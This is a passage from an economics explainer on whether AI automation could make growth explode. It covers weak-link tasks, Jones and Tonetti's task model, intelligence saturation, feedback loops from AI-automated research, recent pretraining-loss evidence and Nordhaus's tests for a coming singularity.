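No physical economy can produce an infinite amount, so an infinite result means that the model has left out a limit. Simple models of bacterial growth have a milder version of this problem. If a bacterium's descendants kept doubling every 20 minutes, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Bacteria can multiply that quickly, but only until they run out of food.

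The missing limit may come very late. Suppose output can rise only 5,000-fold before it needs all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The Type II economy reaches this ceiling after 98.6 years, when it is growing by about 140% a year. The limit rules out infinite output but changes only the last 17 months of the century. It might also be too strict, because people can learn to produce the same output with less energy. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a computation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers.

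Time may be a tighter limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, published by the research group Forethought, shows that growth can't become infinite unless the time needed to go round the feedback loop shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the Type II example, the 40th doubling would take about 20 minutes and the 60th about a second. Nobody can build a factory or test a drug that quickly. If each doubling took at least a year, the economy would leave the Type II path around year 97, when output would be about 1,000 times its starting level, and then double every year.

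So we can reject the infinity without rejecting the acceleration that comes before it. How much of the acceleration to believe depends on when real limits start to constrain growth, and we can't learn that from a formula that leaves them out.

*Transformative growth with AI is likely, explosive growth is science fiction*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warns more generally that all economic models simplify, and that a harmless simplification may become serious when economists use a model far from the conditions it was built for. Erdil and Besiroglu share this concern, although they consider explosive growth about as likely as not this century. Economists have tested their models only on economies that grow by a few per cent a year and need people for most tasks, so the warning applies just as much to a forecast that growth will stay at 2% after full automation.

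Even the way statisticians measure growth could mislead us. Trammell (2025) explains in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* that GDP growth is the average growth rate of the quantity of each good, weighted by its share of spending. Suppose machine-made goods become so plentiful that people spend only 1% of their money on them and 99% on a fixed supply of human services. If the output of machine-made goods then doubled in a year, GDP would grow by just 1%.

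## Can the tasks machines cannot do hold back the whole economy?

A slowdown like the one in that last example happens more gradually in real economies. Economists call it the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who pointed out in the 1960s that performing a string quartet takes as many players and as much time as it did in the nineteenth century. Musicians' pay has risen anyway, because they could otherwise earn more in other jobs, so concerts have become expensive compared with factory goods. If people won't accept more factory goods in place of concerts, a growing share of their spending goes on work that improves slowly, and growth in the whole economy slows towards the rate at which that work improves.

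### Haircuts and televisions

Suppose an economy has 100 workers, half of them making televisions and half cutting hair, and people always want the two in the same proportions. If the television factories become ten times as productive, most of the factory workers become barbers to keep those proportions the same. About nine people now make televisions and 91 cut hair, and the economy produces 82% more of both. Another tenfold improvement in the factories adds only 9%, and a third adds less than 1%. By then factory productivity has risen a thousandfold, but total output hasn't quite doubled, because even 100 barbers could give only twice as many haircuts as the original 50.

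Haircuts are the weak link in this economy, an essential task that limits total output. Conversable Economist recounts that the economist Michael Kremer built a theory around such tasks in 1993, partly inspired by the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle's rubber seals, called O-rings, turned brittle in the cold and leaked, and the other parts were useless without them. Jones makes the same point in his slides, noting that making 17 links of a 20-link chain infinitely strong may achieve little.

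Weak links can be good for the people who work on them. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are more radiologists now, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to everything they do besides reading scans. He expects Uber drivers to do worse, because a self-driving car takes over the whole job.

How tightly a weak link holds the economy back depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. In the television example, σ was zero because people wouldn't accept more televisions in place of haircuts. Computers provide some evidence that σ is below 1 in practice. If it were above 1, people would have spent a growing share of their money on computing as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti report that computers' share of income in US private business rose from 3.7% to 4.3% in the dot-com boom, but has since fallen to 3.0%.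 That is what we would expect if σ is below 1, although the data come from late 2024 and miss much of the recent spending on AI data centres.

### What infinite productivity is worth

Jones and Tonetti derive a simple formula for the most an economy can gain from automating some of its tasks. Suppose machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. In the production function with a constant σ, output Y raised to the power ρ = (σ − 1)/σ is a sum with one term for each group of tasks. In a competitive market, each group's share of that sum equals its share of costs, so the tasks to be automated contribute s × Y^ρ and the rest contribute (1 − s) × Y^ρ.

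When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so a group's term shrinks to zero as its output becomes infinite. Only the other term is left:

(new Y)^ρ = (1 − s) × (old Y)^ρ.

Solving for the ratio of new to old output gives

new Y / old Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The formula is easiest to picture when σ is 0.5, because the exponent is then 1 and tasks combine like the stages of a journey, whose times add up. If the motorway takes up 2% of a delivery's time, a van that crossed it instantly could make about 2% more deliveries. Jones's earlier figure of 2% for unlimited software comes from the same calculation.

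Jones and Tonetti assume that cognitive work accounts for half of what workers earn, or about one third of all income. If machines did all of this work infinitely well, with σ at 0.3, output would rise by only 19% (1.5^0.43 ≈ 1.19).

| σ | Gain from infinite software (s = 2%) | Gain from infinite cognitive work (s = 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 5% | 158% |
| 0.9 | 20% | about 3,700% |
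| 1 | infinite | infinite |

The last row shows why many people expect so much more from AI. When σ is 1, no task is a weak link, so unlimited software alone would produce unlimited food and housing. Jones and Tonetti consider this a good reason to think σ is lower.

But even the more plausible values differ widely. The estimates they cite for the elasticity between capital and labour run from 0.3, the average in a review of many studies, to 0.7. They choose 0.3 because the elasticity between tasks should be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour. When machines get cheaper, firms also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are. Moving from 0.3 to 0.7 raises the gain from infinite cognitive work eightfold.

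As before, the gain is larger if the people AI replaces can do the remaining work. If all the freed workers and equipment moved into that work and did it equally well, the exponent would be 1/(1 − σ), and the gain from cognitive work at σ = 0.3 would be 78%. So 19% is a reasonable estimate of the gain before people retrain, but too low for the long run if many of them can retrain.

### Where past growth came from

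Jones and Tonetti also use the task model to work out how much of US growth since 1950 came from automation. In the model, handing a task to a machine doesn't raise productivity immediately. In the warehouse example, the firm switches to the robot when the robot's cost falls to 30 cents a box, the same as the worker's, so at first the firm saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the robot keeps getting better and the worker mostly doesn't. If the robot's cost falls by 3.6% a year, moving a box costs about 21 cents after a decade.

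For the whole economy, this means that

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people),

where the baseline combines general technology with people getting better at their tasks. TFP in US private business grew by 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the baseline was about zero. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, and capital received 35% of income, so the other term comes to about 1.3 points and accounts for all the growth.

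They then ask what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but the machines had kept improving just as fast. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared. Like the television factories, the machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did, and their share of income would have fallen to almost nothing. On this account, growth has depended on constantly finding new tasks for machines.

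For these estimates, Jones and Tonetti assume that the tasks firms automate use at least as much labour, on average, as the tasks still left to people. They base this on Moravec's paradox, since machines are often good at tasks that take people a long time and therefore cost a lot in wages.

They also needed to know when machines took over each task, which no statistical agency records. They asked ChatGPT, and they call the resulting measurement "heroic". ChatGPT listed 100 or more essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By its estimates, the automated share for private business as a whole rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. If so, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

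If that rate were half as high, the machines' advantage over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the January 2026 version of the paper, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results. Their estimate of the machines' advantage also fell, from 5 points or more in that version to 3 or more in the March version. The theory gives good reason to believe that automating new tasks mattered a great deal, but the 87% estimate could easily change.

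### Two simulated futures

To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. This creates a feedback loop between ideas and automation, similar to those in the previous section. They call this loop a flywheel. Weak links slow it down, and so does the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas, which they assume.

In one simulation, AI continues the pattern of the past 70 years. Growth in income per person rises slowly, from 2% to about 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, people are only 13% richer than they would be with steady growth.

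In the other simulation, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the industry that makes computers, which is 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2% in 2020, twice its historical average, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Incomes become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person. In a revised version that Jones showed in May 2026, growth reaches 13% by 2040. The simulation describes what might happen if AI made the whole economy behave like the computer industry, which hasn't happened so far. Jones and Tonetti treat the two simulations as extremes and expect something in between.

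Whether growth eventually explodes depends on a number they call Φ, which plays the same role as the loop gain in the previous section. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth per person settles at Φ/(1 − Φ) times the growth of the population. This applies when the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero but never quite reaches it. Their approximation is

Φ ≈ [improvement of people + automation rate/(1 − σ)] / growth of total output.

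With people improving by 0.5% a year, an automation rate of 1.7%, σ at 0.3 and total growth of 3%, Φ is just under 1, compared with about 2 for the computer industry. The slow simulation is therefore close to the point where growth explodes, and its full version grows by 19% a year in the very distant future. If the automation rate were half what ChatGPT estimated, Φ would be 0.57 and long-run growth would be only 1.3% a year. If σ were 0.5, Φ would be 1.3 and growth would explode. The claim that growth accelerates slowly over the next few decades is much safer than any claim about long-run growth.

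*Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's summary of a talk by Jones and Tonetti, notes that a slow acceleration might give people time to deal with inequality and the dangers of AI. In his essay, Jones worries more about the dangers. A chain breaks if any link does, so someone who used AI to hack the financial system could do enormous damage long before AI had automated enough work to make everyone rich.

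### The last few per cent

In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, if people always have to do 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines take over that 3% too, output becomes proportional to capital, the machines keep improving, and growth explodes.

Such a small share of tasks can matter so much for the same reason that haircuts did. As the number of machines grows without limit, everyone moves into the tasks that are left, and output comes to depend only on what people can produce there. With σ at 0.3 and Jones and Tonetti's figures for today's economy, the ceiling on income is about 8.5 times its present level if 5% of tasks stay human, and about 18 times if 3% do. Beyond that ceiling, incomes can rise only as fast as people get better at those tasks.

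These ceilings are a long way off. At 2% growth a year, incomes would take about 145 years to rise 18-fold. This helps explain why, in the slow simulation, the paths with and without permanent human tasks look almost identical for 75 years. We could have ordinary growth for most of a century without knowing which path we were on.

A permanent weak link also reverses the outlook for workers, because machines become so plentiful that their share of income falls to zero and labour's rises to 100%. Everyone could be many times richer than today, even if the economy by then barely grows.

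A task can limit growth permanently only if machines can never do it and the economy can't do without it. Jones and Tonetti list some work that they think people will do for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring an old building, running a kindergarten and playing professional sport. No task on their list clearly meets both conditions. Rewiring is probably essential, but nothing suggests that machines could never do it. Sport may always need human players because fans want them, but other production doesn't depend on it, so it is what Restrepo calls supplementary work.

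### Intelligence in a physical world

A bottleneck is most likely to last in physical work. *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work* (Kording and Marinescu, 2025) divides the economy into an intelligence sector, which includes anything a person could do remotely, and a physical sector. Surgery and classroom teaching count as physical, however much thought they take, because someone has to be there.

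Their reasoning comes from robotics and neuroscience. An arm or the shovel of an excavator changes the world, and intelligence decides how to use it well. A better controller wastes fewer movements, but once there is no waste left, more intelligence can't make the shovel dig any faster. They call this intelligence saturation. In their model, output is

Y = [(1 − τ) × I^ρ + τ × P^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where I is the output of the intelligence sector, P is the output of the physical sector and τ is the weight of physical work. They use an elasticity estimated for labour and capital in manufacturing, which is below 1. If P stays fixed and I becomes infinite, output reaches the limit in Jones and Tonetti's formula, with s as the intelligence sector's share of costs.

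They also allow for diminishing returns within AI itself, because researchers have found that a model's performance rises less than proportionally with computing power. If doubling the useful output of AI took four times the computing power, the economy would approach the limit half as fast.

The paper treats intelligence work and physical work as separate sectors because they expand at such different speeds. It estimates that the price of AI work halves about every six months, whereas the amount of capital in use in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024. The price of industrial robots fell from over $100,000 to about $20,000 over 30 years, and the decline is slowing. People therefore lose intelligence tasks first and crowd into physical work. In the main simulation, where the amount of AI capital is fixed, wages rise at first and then fall. If AI capital doubles every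 six months, wages keep rising until some time after AI has taken over all the intelligence tasks, and then level off.

Kording and Marinescu offer evidence that intelligence has diminishing returns. Among the highest earners in one study, those who earned more had slightly lower cognitive ability. A study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel prizewinners because their IQs were too low. Computers and communications technology added no more than a percentage point to annual growth even at their peak. Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time.

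Most of this evidence only weakly supports a claim about advanced AI. Differences in IQ between people are tiny compared with the difference between a million researchers and a billion. The Danish workers used early chatbots that helped with parts of their jobs, and firms had hardly begun to reorganise around them. The history of computers is better evidence, because computing improved enormously for decades with little effect on growth. But that evidence is also limited, because computers before AI couldn't make decisions such as what to do with an excavator.

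The saturation point could also be quite high. If the intelligence sector accounts for half of costs, unlimited intelligence raises output fivefold when σ is 0.7. At 2% annual growth, a fivefold rise takes about 80 years. The saturation point also rises if the physical sector, P, grows, as it would if AI helped people design better machines and run the factories that build them.

### Can you have too much intelligence?

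In September 2026, Smith asked on his blog Noahpinion why life had changed so little when machines were already smarter than people in many ways. One explanation is that other things hold the economy back. Another is that being smarter is less useful than clever people like to think. The AI researcher François Chollet compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder, because after a certain point there is little left to improve.

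Smith gives two reasons why this might be true. One is that even a perfect mind can't extract information that the data don't contain. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting elections, because so much of the outcome depends on chance. The other is chaos, in which tiny errors grow until they ruin a forecast. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measuring the weather a thousand times more precisely makes the forecast useful for only about 20 more days.

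Smith nevertheless thinks that AI could raise productivity enormously without being much smarter than a person. People can run more AI workers by building more data centres, whereas the number of human minds depends on the birth rate. AI could also learn skills that no single person can explain. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre tall. Nobody could write down exactly how the company does this, because each employee knows different tricks. Smith suggests that AI could watch everyone at work, combine what they know and keep trying small improvements. AI might also find laws of nature that are too complicated for people to understand but still reliable enough to use, as it seems to have done with language.

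Smith's argument about replication is the most convincing of these because it needs no new kind of discovery. Even if each mind brings diminishing returns, a country could still have a trillion of them. But other workers would still have to keep up, so a trillion minds that can't do physical work would run into Kording and Marinescu's limit. The Zeiss example is more promising for growth because AI could improve physical production itself in this way, though Smith offers this only as a possibility.

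### Removing the weak links

Economists estimate σ from a period when each machine did a narrow range of tasks, and σ may change when one system can learn almost any task. Kording and Marinescu point out that technology may turn physical tasks into virtual ones, as when a video call replaces a business trip. This would raise σ, and the table of gains showed how much difference even a moderate rise could make.

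Inventors can also choose to work on the bottlenecks, a possibility that Coey notes is missing from Jones and Tonetti's model. The more a task holds back the economy, the more money there is in automating it. In the television example, after the first tenfold improvement in the factories, making barbers 10% more productive would be worth as much as a second tenfold improvement. The potential profit gives AI companies a strong reason to work on robots, though it doesn't guarantee that every task can be automated.

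In July 2026, the blog Bayesian Investor published the most direct reply to Jones and Tonetti. It argued that σ matters only while people are the weak links, because the supply of people can't grow quickly. Once robots can do the same work, anyone can build more of whatever is scarce, and all the tasks can expand together. The blog predicts general-purpose robots by about 2030 and growth of at least 30% by 2040. It also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show the effects of AI's ability to learn many kinds of task.

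By Jones and Tonetti's equations, reaching 30% growth would mean automating about 21% of the remaining human tasks every year, compared with a historical rate of 1.7%. While labour's share of income is steady, automation adds its rate divided by 1 − σ to the growth of income per person, so the historical rate adds about 2.4 points. In Korinek and Suh's model, once automation exceeds 18% a year, investment in machines can't keep up, so a shortage of capital might slow growth before the last tasks disappeared.

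Automating 21% of the remaining human tasks in a year is less extreme than it sounds when few are left. Suppose machines take over 1% of all tasks each year. That is about 5% of the remaining human tasks when people still do 19% of all tasks, but 20% when they do only 5%. Weak links therefore delay much of the gain until automation is nearly complete, and then the gain can come quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that rapid automation could by itself cause explosive growth, though perhaps only temporarily.

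The blog's predicted date for robots is harder to accept. It infers fast progress in physical work from fast progress in cognitive work, but the robots described earlier still failed 44% of trials in unfamiliar homes. Self-driving cars also suggest that physical work could take longer to automate. Jones notes that more than 20 years have passed since the 2005 driverless car race run by DARPA, a US defence research agency, and driving is only one physical task.

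Even robots that can do everything won't remove every bottleneck. Bayesian Investor expects energy to be among the next, and Erdil and Besiroglu add land and capital that takes time to build. But Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who raise these objections rarely calculate how much growth the bottleneck would still allow. In the earlier example, where land received 5% of income and machines did all the work, the fixed supply of land still allowed growth of 27% a year.

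## Can AI that improves AI make growth explode?

With a fixed supply of land, how much the economy can grow depends on how fast technology improves. AI that does research could speed up this improvement, including improvement in AI itself. Ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which slows progress. But each advance in AI lets a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, which speeds it up.

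### Harder ideas, more researchers

Economists describe this contest with an idea production function, a formula for how much research improves technology each year. A common version is

yearly improvement in Z = c × R^λ × Z^φ,

where c is a constant, R is research effort and λ measures how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers often duplicate each other's work. As before, φ measures how much existing technology helps research. If φ is below 1, a fixed group of researchers improves technology by a smaller percentage each year, so steady growth takes more and more researchers.

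How many more depends on the ratio r = λ/(1 − φ). If research effort rises by 1% and stays higher, technology ends up about r percent better than it would have been. When growth is steady, r equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, so economists can estimate r from historical data.

Computer chips have an unusually high r. Chip makers' research effort grew by about 7% a year between 1971 and 2014, an 18-fold rise that Thorstad counts as evidence against a singularity. But the power of chips doubled roughly every two years, or grew about 35% a year. Dividing 35% by 7% gives an r of about 5.

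Suppose AI does all the research on AI software, and a 1% improvement in the software lets a company run 1% more AI researchers. R is then proportional to Z, so the yearly improvement is proportional to Z^(λ+φ). This is the Type II formula, with ε equal to λ + φ − 1. Growth accelerates if r is above 1 but fades if r is below 1, even with AI doing all the research.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that AI software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. The first AI that can do all AI research might then lead to far better AI within months, without new chips.

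The evidence for this is shaky, because nobody can measure software progress well. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls severalfold a year, perhaps tenfold or more. But different statistical assumptions could change some of the estimates by nearly a factor of ten. If research effort grows by 50% a year and software improves by 110%, r is 2.2 and progress explodes. But if the true rate of software improvement is a third of that, r is about 0.7 and progress slows down.

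### A network of research sectors

AI can improve technologies other than its own software. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which progress in one sector can help others. A company can run more AI workers if it has better algorithms, better chips or more money to spend on chips. Once AI does part of the research in every sector, better chips increase the number of AI researchers in all of them.

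Automation therefore offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, because research effort in each sector no longer depends only on the number of human scientists. It also makes discoveries in one sector spill over more strongly into the others. Higher output strengthens both effects, because people can spend some of it on more chips.

A simplified version shows how the loops add up. Suppose AI does a share f of the tasks in every sector, people do the rest, and σ is 1. Let r be 5 for chips, 1 for algorithms and one third for technology in general. The table shows the long-run effect of a 1% rise in the number of AI workers.

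| What the extra AI workers do | Why this leads to more AI workers | Further rise in their number |
|---|---|---|
| Produce goods and services | More money for chips | f × 1% |
| Improve general technology | More money for chips | f × 0.5% |
| Improve algorithms | More AI workers per chip | f × 1% |
| Design better chips | More computing power for the same money | f × 5% |
| Total | | f × 7.5% |

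General technology adds 0.5 instead of one third because people invest part of the extra output in machines, as in Zeira's model. Growth explodes if each rise in the number of AI workers leads to a still larger rise. This happens when f × 7.5 is more than 1, so AI would have to do only about 13% of tasks.

Davidson and colleagues also report a threshold of 13% in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers. They calculate it from labour's share of income and historical estimates of the returns to research. In their model, automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on an explosion as automating a task in goods production, compared with five times as much in the table.

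In Aghion and colleagues' example, machines had to do more than half of all tasks when technology neither helped nor hindered research. The threshold here is much lower, mainly because of chips. If r for chips were 1 instead of 5, the total in the table would be f × 3.5%, and the threshold would rise to 29%. The 13% figure therefore depends on AI researchers matching a record that people achieved largely by shrinking transistors, and transistors can't keep shrinking forever.

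### Why the effects start slowly

Automation below the threshold still raises growth, but modestly at first. In the simplified version, if AI does 4% of tasks, a 1% rise in the number of AI workers leads to a further rise of 0.3%, then 0.09%, and so on, for a total of about 1.4%. The total is 2.5% if AI does 8% of tasks, and 10% if it does 12%. Davidson and colleagues find a similar pattern in their model, where 8% automation doubles the economy's long-run growth rate and another five percentage points make growth explode.

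Even above the threshold, an explosion can take a long time. By the Type II formula, growth that starts at 2% a year takes 500 years to become infinite if ε is 0.1. Davidson and colleagues likewise say that an economy just past the threshold may take many decades to explode.

But Davidson and colleagues also describe a scenario in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector, and a singularity follows within six years. In the simplified version, the software loop alone would only just reach the threshold, and the 5% elsewhere pushes the economy over it. The singularity comes so soon because AI was already improving quickly. They cite estimates that the computing power needed for a given level of performance has fallen by about two thirds a year, and that the world's stock of AI chips has doubled every seven months since 2022. If software becomes three times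 as efficient every year, its growth rate is about 110% with continuous compounding. With ε at 0.15, the Type II formula then gives an explosion after six years, compared with 333 years if growth started at 2%.

Davidson and colleagues call the six-year figure a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Both that figure and the 13% threshold assume that σ is 1, which means that no task is a weak link. This assumption fits poorly with history. If σ were 1, capital's share of income would have risen as machines took over more tasks, but it stayed near one third.

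If σ is below 1, each additional AI worker adds less, because the tasks that only people can do limit output. Davidson and colleagues accept this and show that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation, machines took over 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year, and growth fell just short of exploding. Whether growth explodes therefore depends mostly on how quickly automation spreads, which the 13% threshold doesn't measure.

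### Learning from the work itself

Growth could also explode without any AI researchers. Firms that use AI collect records of the work, such as phone calls, legal cases and failed attempts to pick up a box, which developers can use to train better AI. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) build a task model of this loop in *Data-Driven Automation*. Each task generates data that never wear out, and more data make machines better at the task, though with diminishing returns. Better machines produce more, which generates more data, and in time they become cheaper than people at more tasks.

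If nobody can add machines, this loop is slow. Farboodi and colleagues show that the share of tasks done by people shrinks according to a power law. If, for example, the share is inversely proportional to time and people do 20% of tasks after ten years, they do 10% after 20 years, 5% after 40 and 2.5% after 80. Each halving takes twice as long as the one before. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but they have so little data on those tasks that their owners earn more by using the machines elsewhere.

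Once people can invest in more machines, output becomes infinite at a finite date. This holds even if tasks are strong complements, extra data help less and less, and machines wear out quickly. More machines generate more data. The data make existing machines more productive and let machines take over more tasks, which makes it worth building even more machines. Wages stagnate in the long run, as they did in the earlier economy where people and robots were interchangeable.

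In this model, machines replace workers faster when tasks are complementary, although complementarity usually protects workers. An economy that needs all tasks in similar proportions has to keep doing the ones machines are bad at, so it keeps collecting data on them. If tasks are easy to substitute and extra data remain useful enough, firms concentrate on what machines already do well. The neglected tasks stay short of data, so people go on doing them and wages can keep rising. This protection disappears if what machines learn from one task helps them with others, in a chain that eventually reaches every task. Automation then spreads through the whole economy, although a few industries with plenty of data may stay far ahead of the rest for a long time.

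The explosion requires data to raise productivity without limit, and Kording and Marinescu's excavator is a good counterexample to that assumption. This loop also starts more slowly than the software loop, because firms have to use AI before they can learn from it. Many will also have reasons not to share the data they record, such as privacy law or fear of competitors.

### Steps that more researchers can't speed up

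Research steps that are hard to improve become bottlenecks and limit how much AI can speed up discovery, according to the summary of Benjamin Jones's 2025 work in *Bridging Distant Ideas*. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for designing it and analysing results and six for trials on patients. If AI did the first part instantly, the drug would still take six years. Research would be two thirds faster, and adding a million AI researchers wouldn't speed it up further.

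A company could test more drugs at once, but it would need more patients, and researchers often have to see the results of one trial before they can design the next. Better simulations might replace some trials, but someone would first have to check them against real patients.

AI may also change which ideas researchers look for. *Bridging Distant Ideas* cites work by Hao and colleagues, who found that natural scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers as those who don't, while the range of topics has narrowed by nearly 5%. The most productive scientists may have been the first to use AI, so we can't attribute the whole difference to AI. Another study suggests that AI can also broaden research. After the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, scientists did more basic research on proteins whose structures had been unknown.

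AI research needs experiments, which use a lot of computing power. If a company has a million AI researchers but the same chips as before, the researchers have to wait to test their ideas, and running them also takes up some of the chips. Suppose thinking and experiments each account for half the cost of AI research, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is 0.5. By Jones and Tonetti's formula, unlimited thinking would then only double research effort. After that, ideas would keep getting harder to find, with no further increase in effort to compensate. Better algorithms can reduce the computing power that experiments need, which would loosen the limit, but researchers may still need to test their best ideas on the largest models.

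Research could also be limited by how many researchers can usefully work at the same time. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two robot factories make twice as many robots as one, but two teams that write the same paper discover no more than one team would. The usual idea production function allows for some duplication through λ, but it still implies that enough researchers could make technology advance at any speed. Trammell finds this implausible, because no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They have to find improvements, make them and test them, often several times in a row.

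He therefore adds the technology for working in parallel to the model, such as tools that coordinate teams of AI agents. Suppose the number of AI researchers doubles every year, but the number that can usefully work together doubles only every two years. After ten years there are 1,024 times as many researchers, but only 32 times as many can usefully work together. If coordination improves at least as fast as the number of researchers grows, the usual results hold. If it improves more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If it improves more slowly still, automated research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate for ever.

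Machines have some advantages in doing research in parallel, because new copies of a model can start with all the knowledge of existing copies and share code and results immediately. But the copies also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He still thinks automated research would probably lead to a technological explosion, but says that hardly anyone has measured how well research can run in parallel. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time to see when extra agents stop helping.

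### Evidence from the AI companies

In November 2026, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which is unusually direct evidence on the speed of AI research (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Developers measure it before they train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027.

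Two days later, the evaluation organisation METR analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which looked at 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Perplexity, which is roughly the number of options the model is choosing between, fell by about 2% a year in the first period and about 14% a year in the second. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power and data, would have suggested a slowdown.

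This may be an early feedback loop, or it may have an ordinary cause. The forum user gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed its problems, applied ideas people had been working on all along, and trained larger models with computing power it already had. The record can't show which explanation is right, because it comes from one company and covers less than a year since the break.

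Two broader indices of AI capability have stayed on trend, without the same break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). In December, METR researchers offered the hypothesis that models differ in how well they use the chance to write more while working on an answer. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore make much better products without lowering the loss, or lower the loss without improving its products by as much.

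Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also wrote that better algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent gains in capability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had typically guessed too high. This supports the idea that research can improve AI quickly without ever-larger training runs. But he called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Algorithms improved while companies were rapidly adding chips, which let researchers run far more experiments each year. Estimates of r that count only the researchers credit them with some of the progress that came from added chips, and so overstate how strong the loop would be with a fixed number of chips.

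These figures don't show how much of the progress was due to AI and how much to people. METR tried to find out at Anthropic, with access to confidential information. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Outsiders therefore can't check how much AI speeds up research, which is the number that matters most for the software loop.

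There is good evidence that AI research is moving quickly, and it is reasonable to suspect that AI is helping. We can infer much less from this about the rest of the economy. A feedback loop should be easiest to start in AI research, because researchers work on computers, can try many ideas on small models first, and have clear scores to improve. People who develop drugs or build power stations have few of these advantages. Even if the loop gave the world unlimited cognitive work, weak links would limit the immediate gain in output. For growth to keep accelerating after that, AI would also have to speed up work in places such as chip factories, hospitals and building sites. We can't tell whether it is doing so from a record of how well models predict OpenAI's code.

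## How close is such growth, by the data and the forecasts?

National statistics are a better guide to the whole economy. The economist William Nordhaus, who counts growth above 20% a year as a singularity, tested US data for signs that one is approaching. He first released the tests in 2015, revised them in 2017 and published them in a journal in 2021. He concluded that the singularity is "not near".

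### Nordhaus's tests

In Nordhaus's simulated explosion, machines improve by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. By the time growth passes 20% a year, capital already receives 80% of income. Because the economy shifts toward capital before growth becomes extreme, Nordhaus looked for early signs of that shift. The table combines the main tests from the 2015 and 2017 versions of his paper.

| If a singularity were coming | What Nordhaus found in the United States |
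|---|---|
| Productivity growth would rise | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 |
| Capital's share of income would head for 100% | It rose by nearly half a percentage point a year after 2000 |
| Capital would grow much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output from 1960 to 2012 |
| Most capital would be information capital | Its share was 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990 and 10.1% in 2012 |
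| Capital would get cheaper ever faster relative to wages | It got cheaper by 1.5% a year in the 1990s and 0.5% a year in 2000–2012 |
| Wages would accelerate | Real pay grew by 2.0% a year in the 1990s and 1.1% a year in 2000–2013 |
| People would spend more of their money on goods that are getting cheaper | They spent slightly less of it on them |
| σ between capital and labour would be above 1 | It was close to 1, and the data can't show on which side |

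Information capital here means information-processing equipment plus intellectual property such as software and research. Its share of all capital and capital's share of income were both rising, but slowly. At the pace since 2000, capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would need more than a century to dominate.

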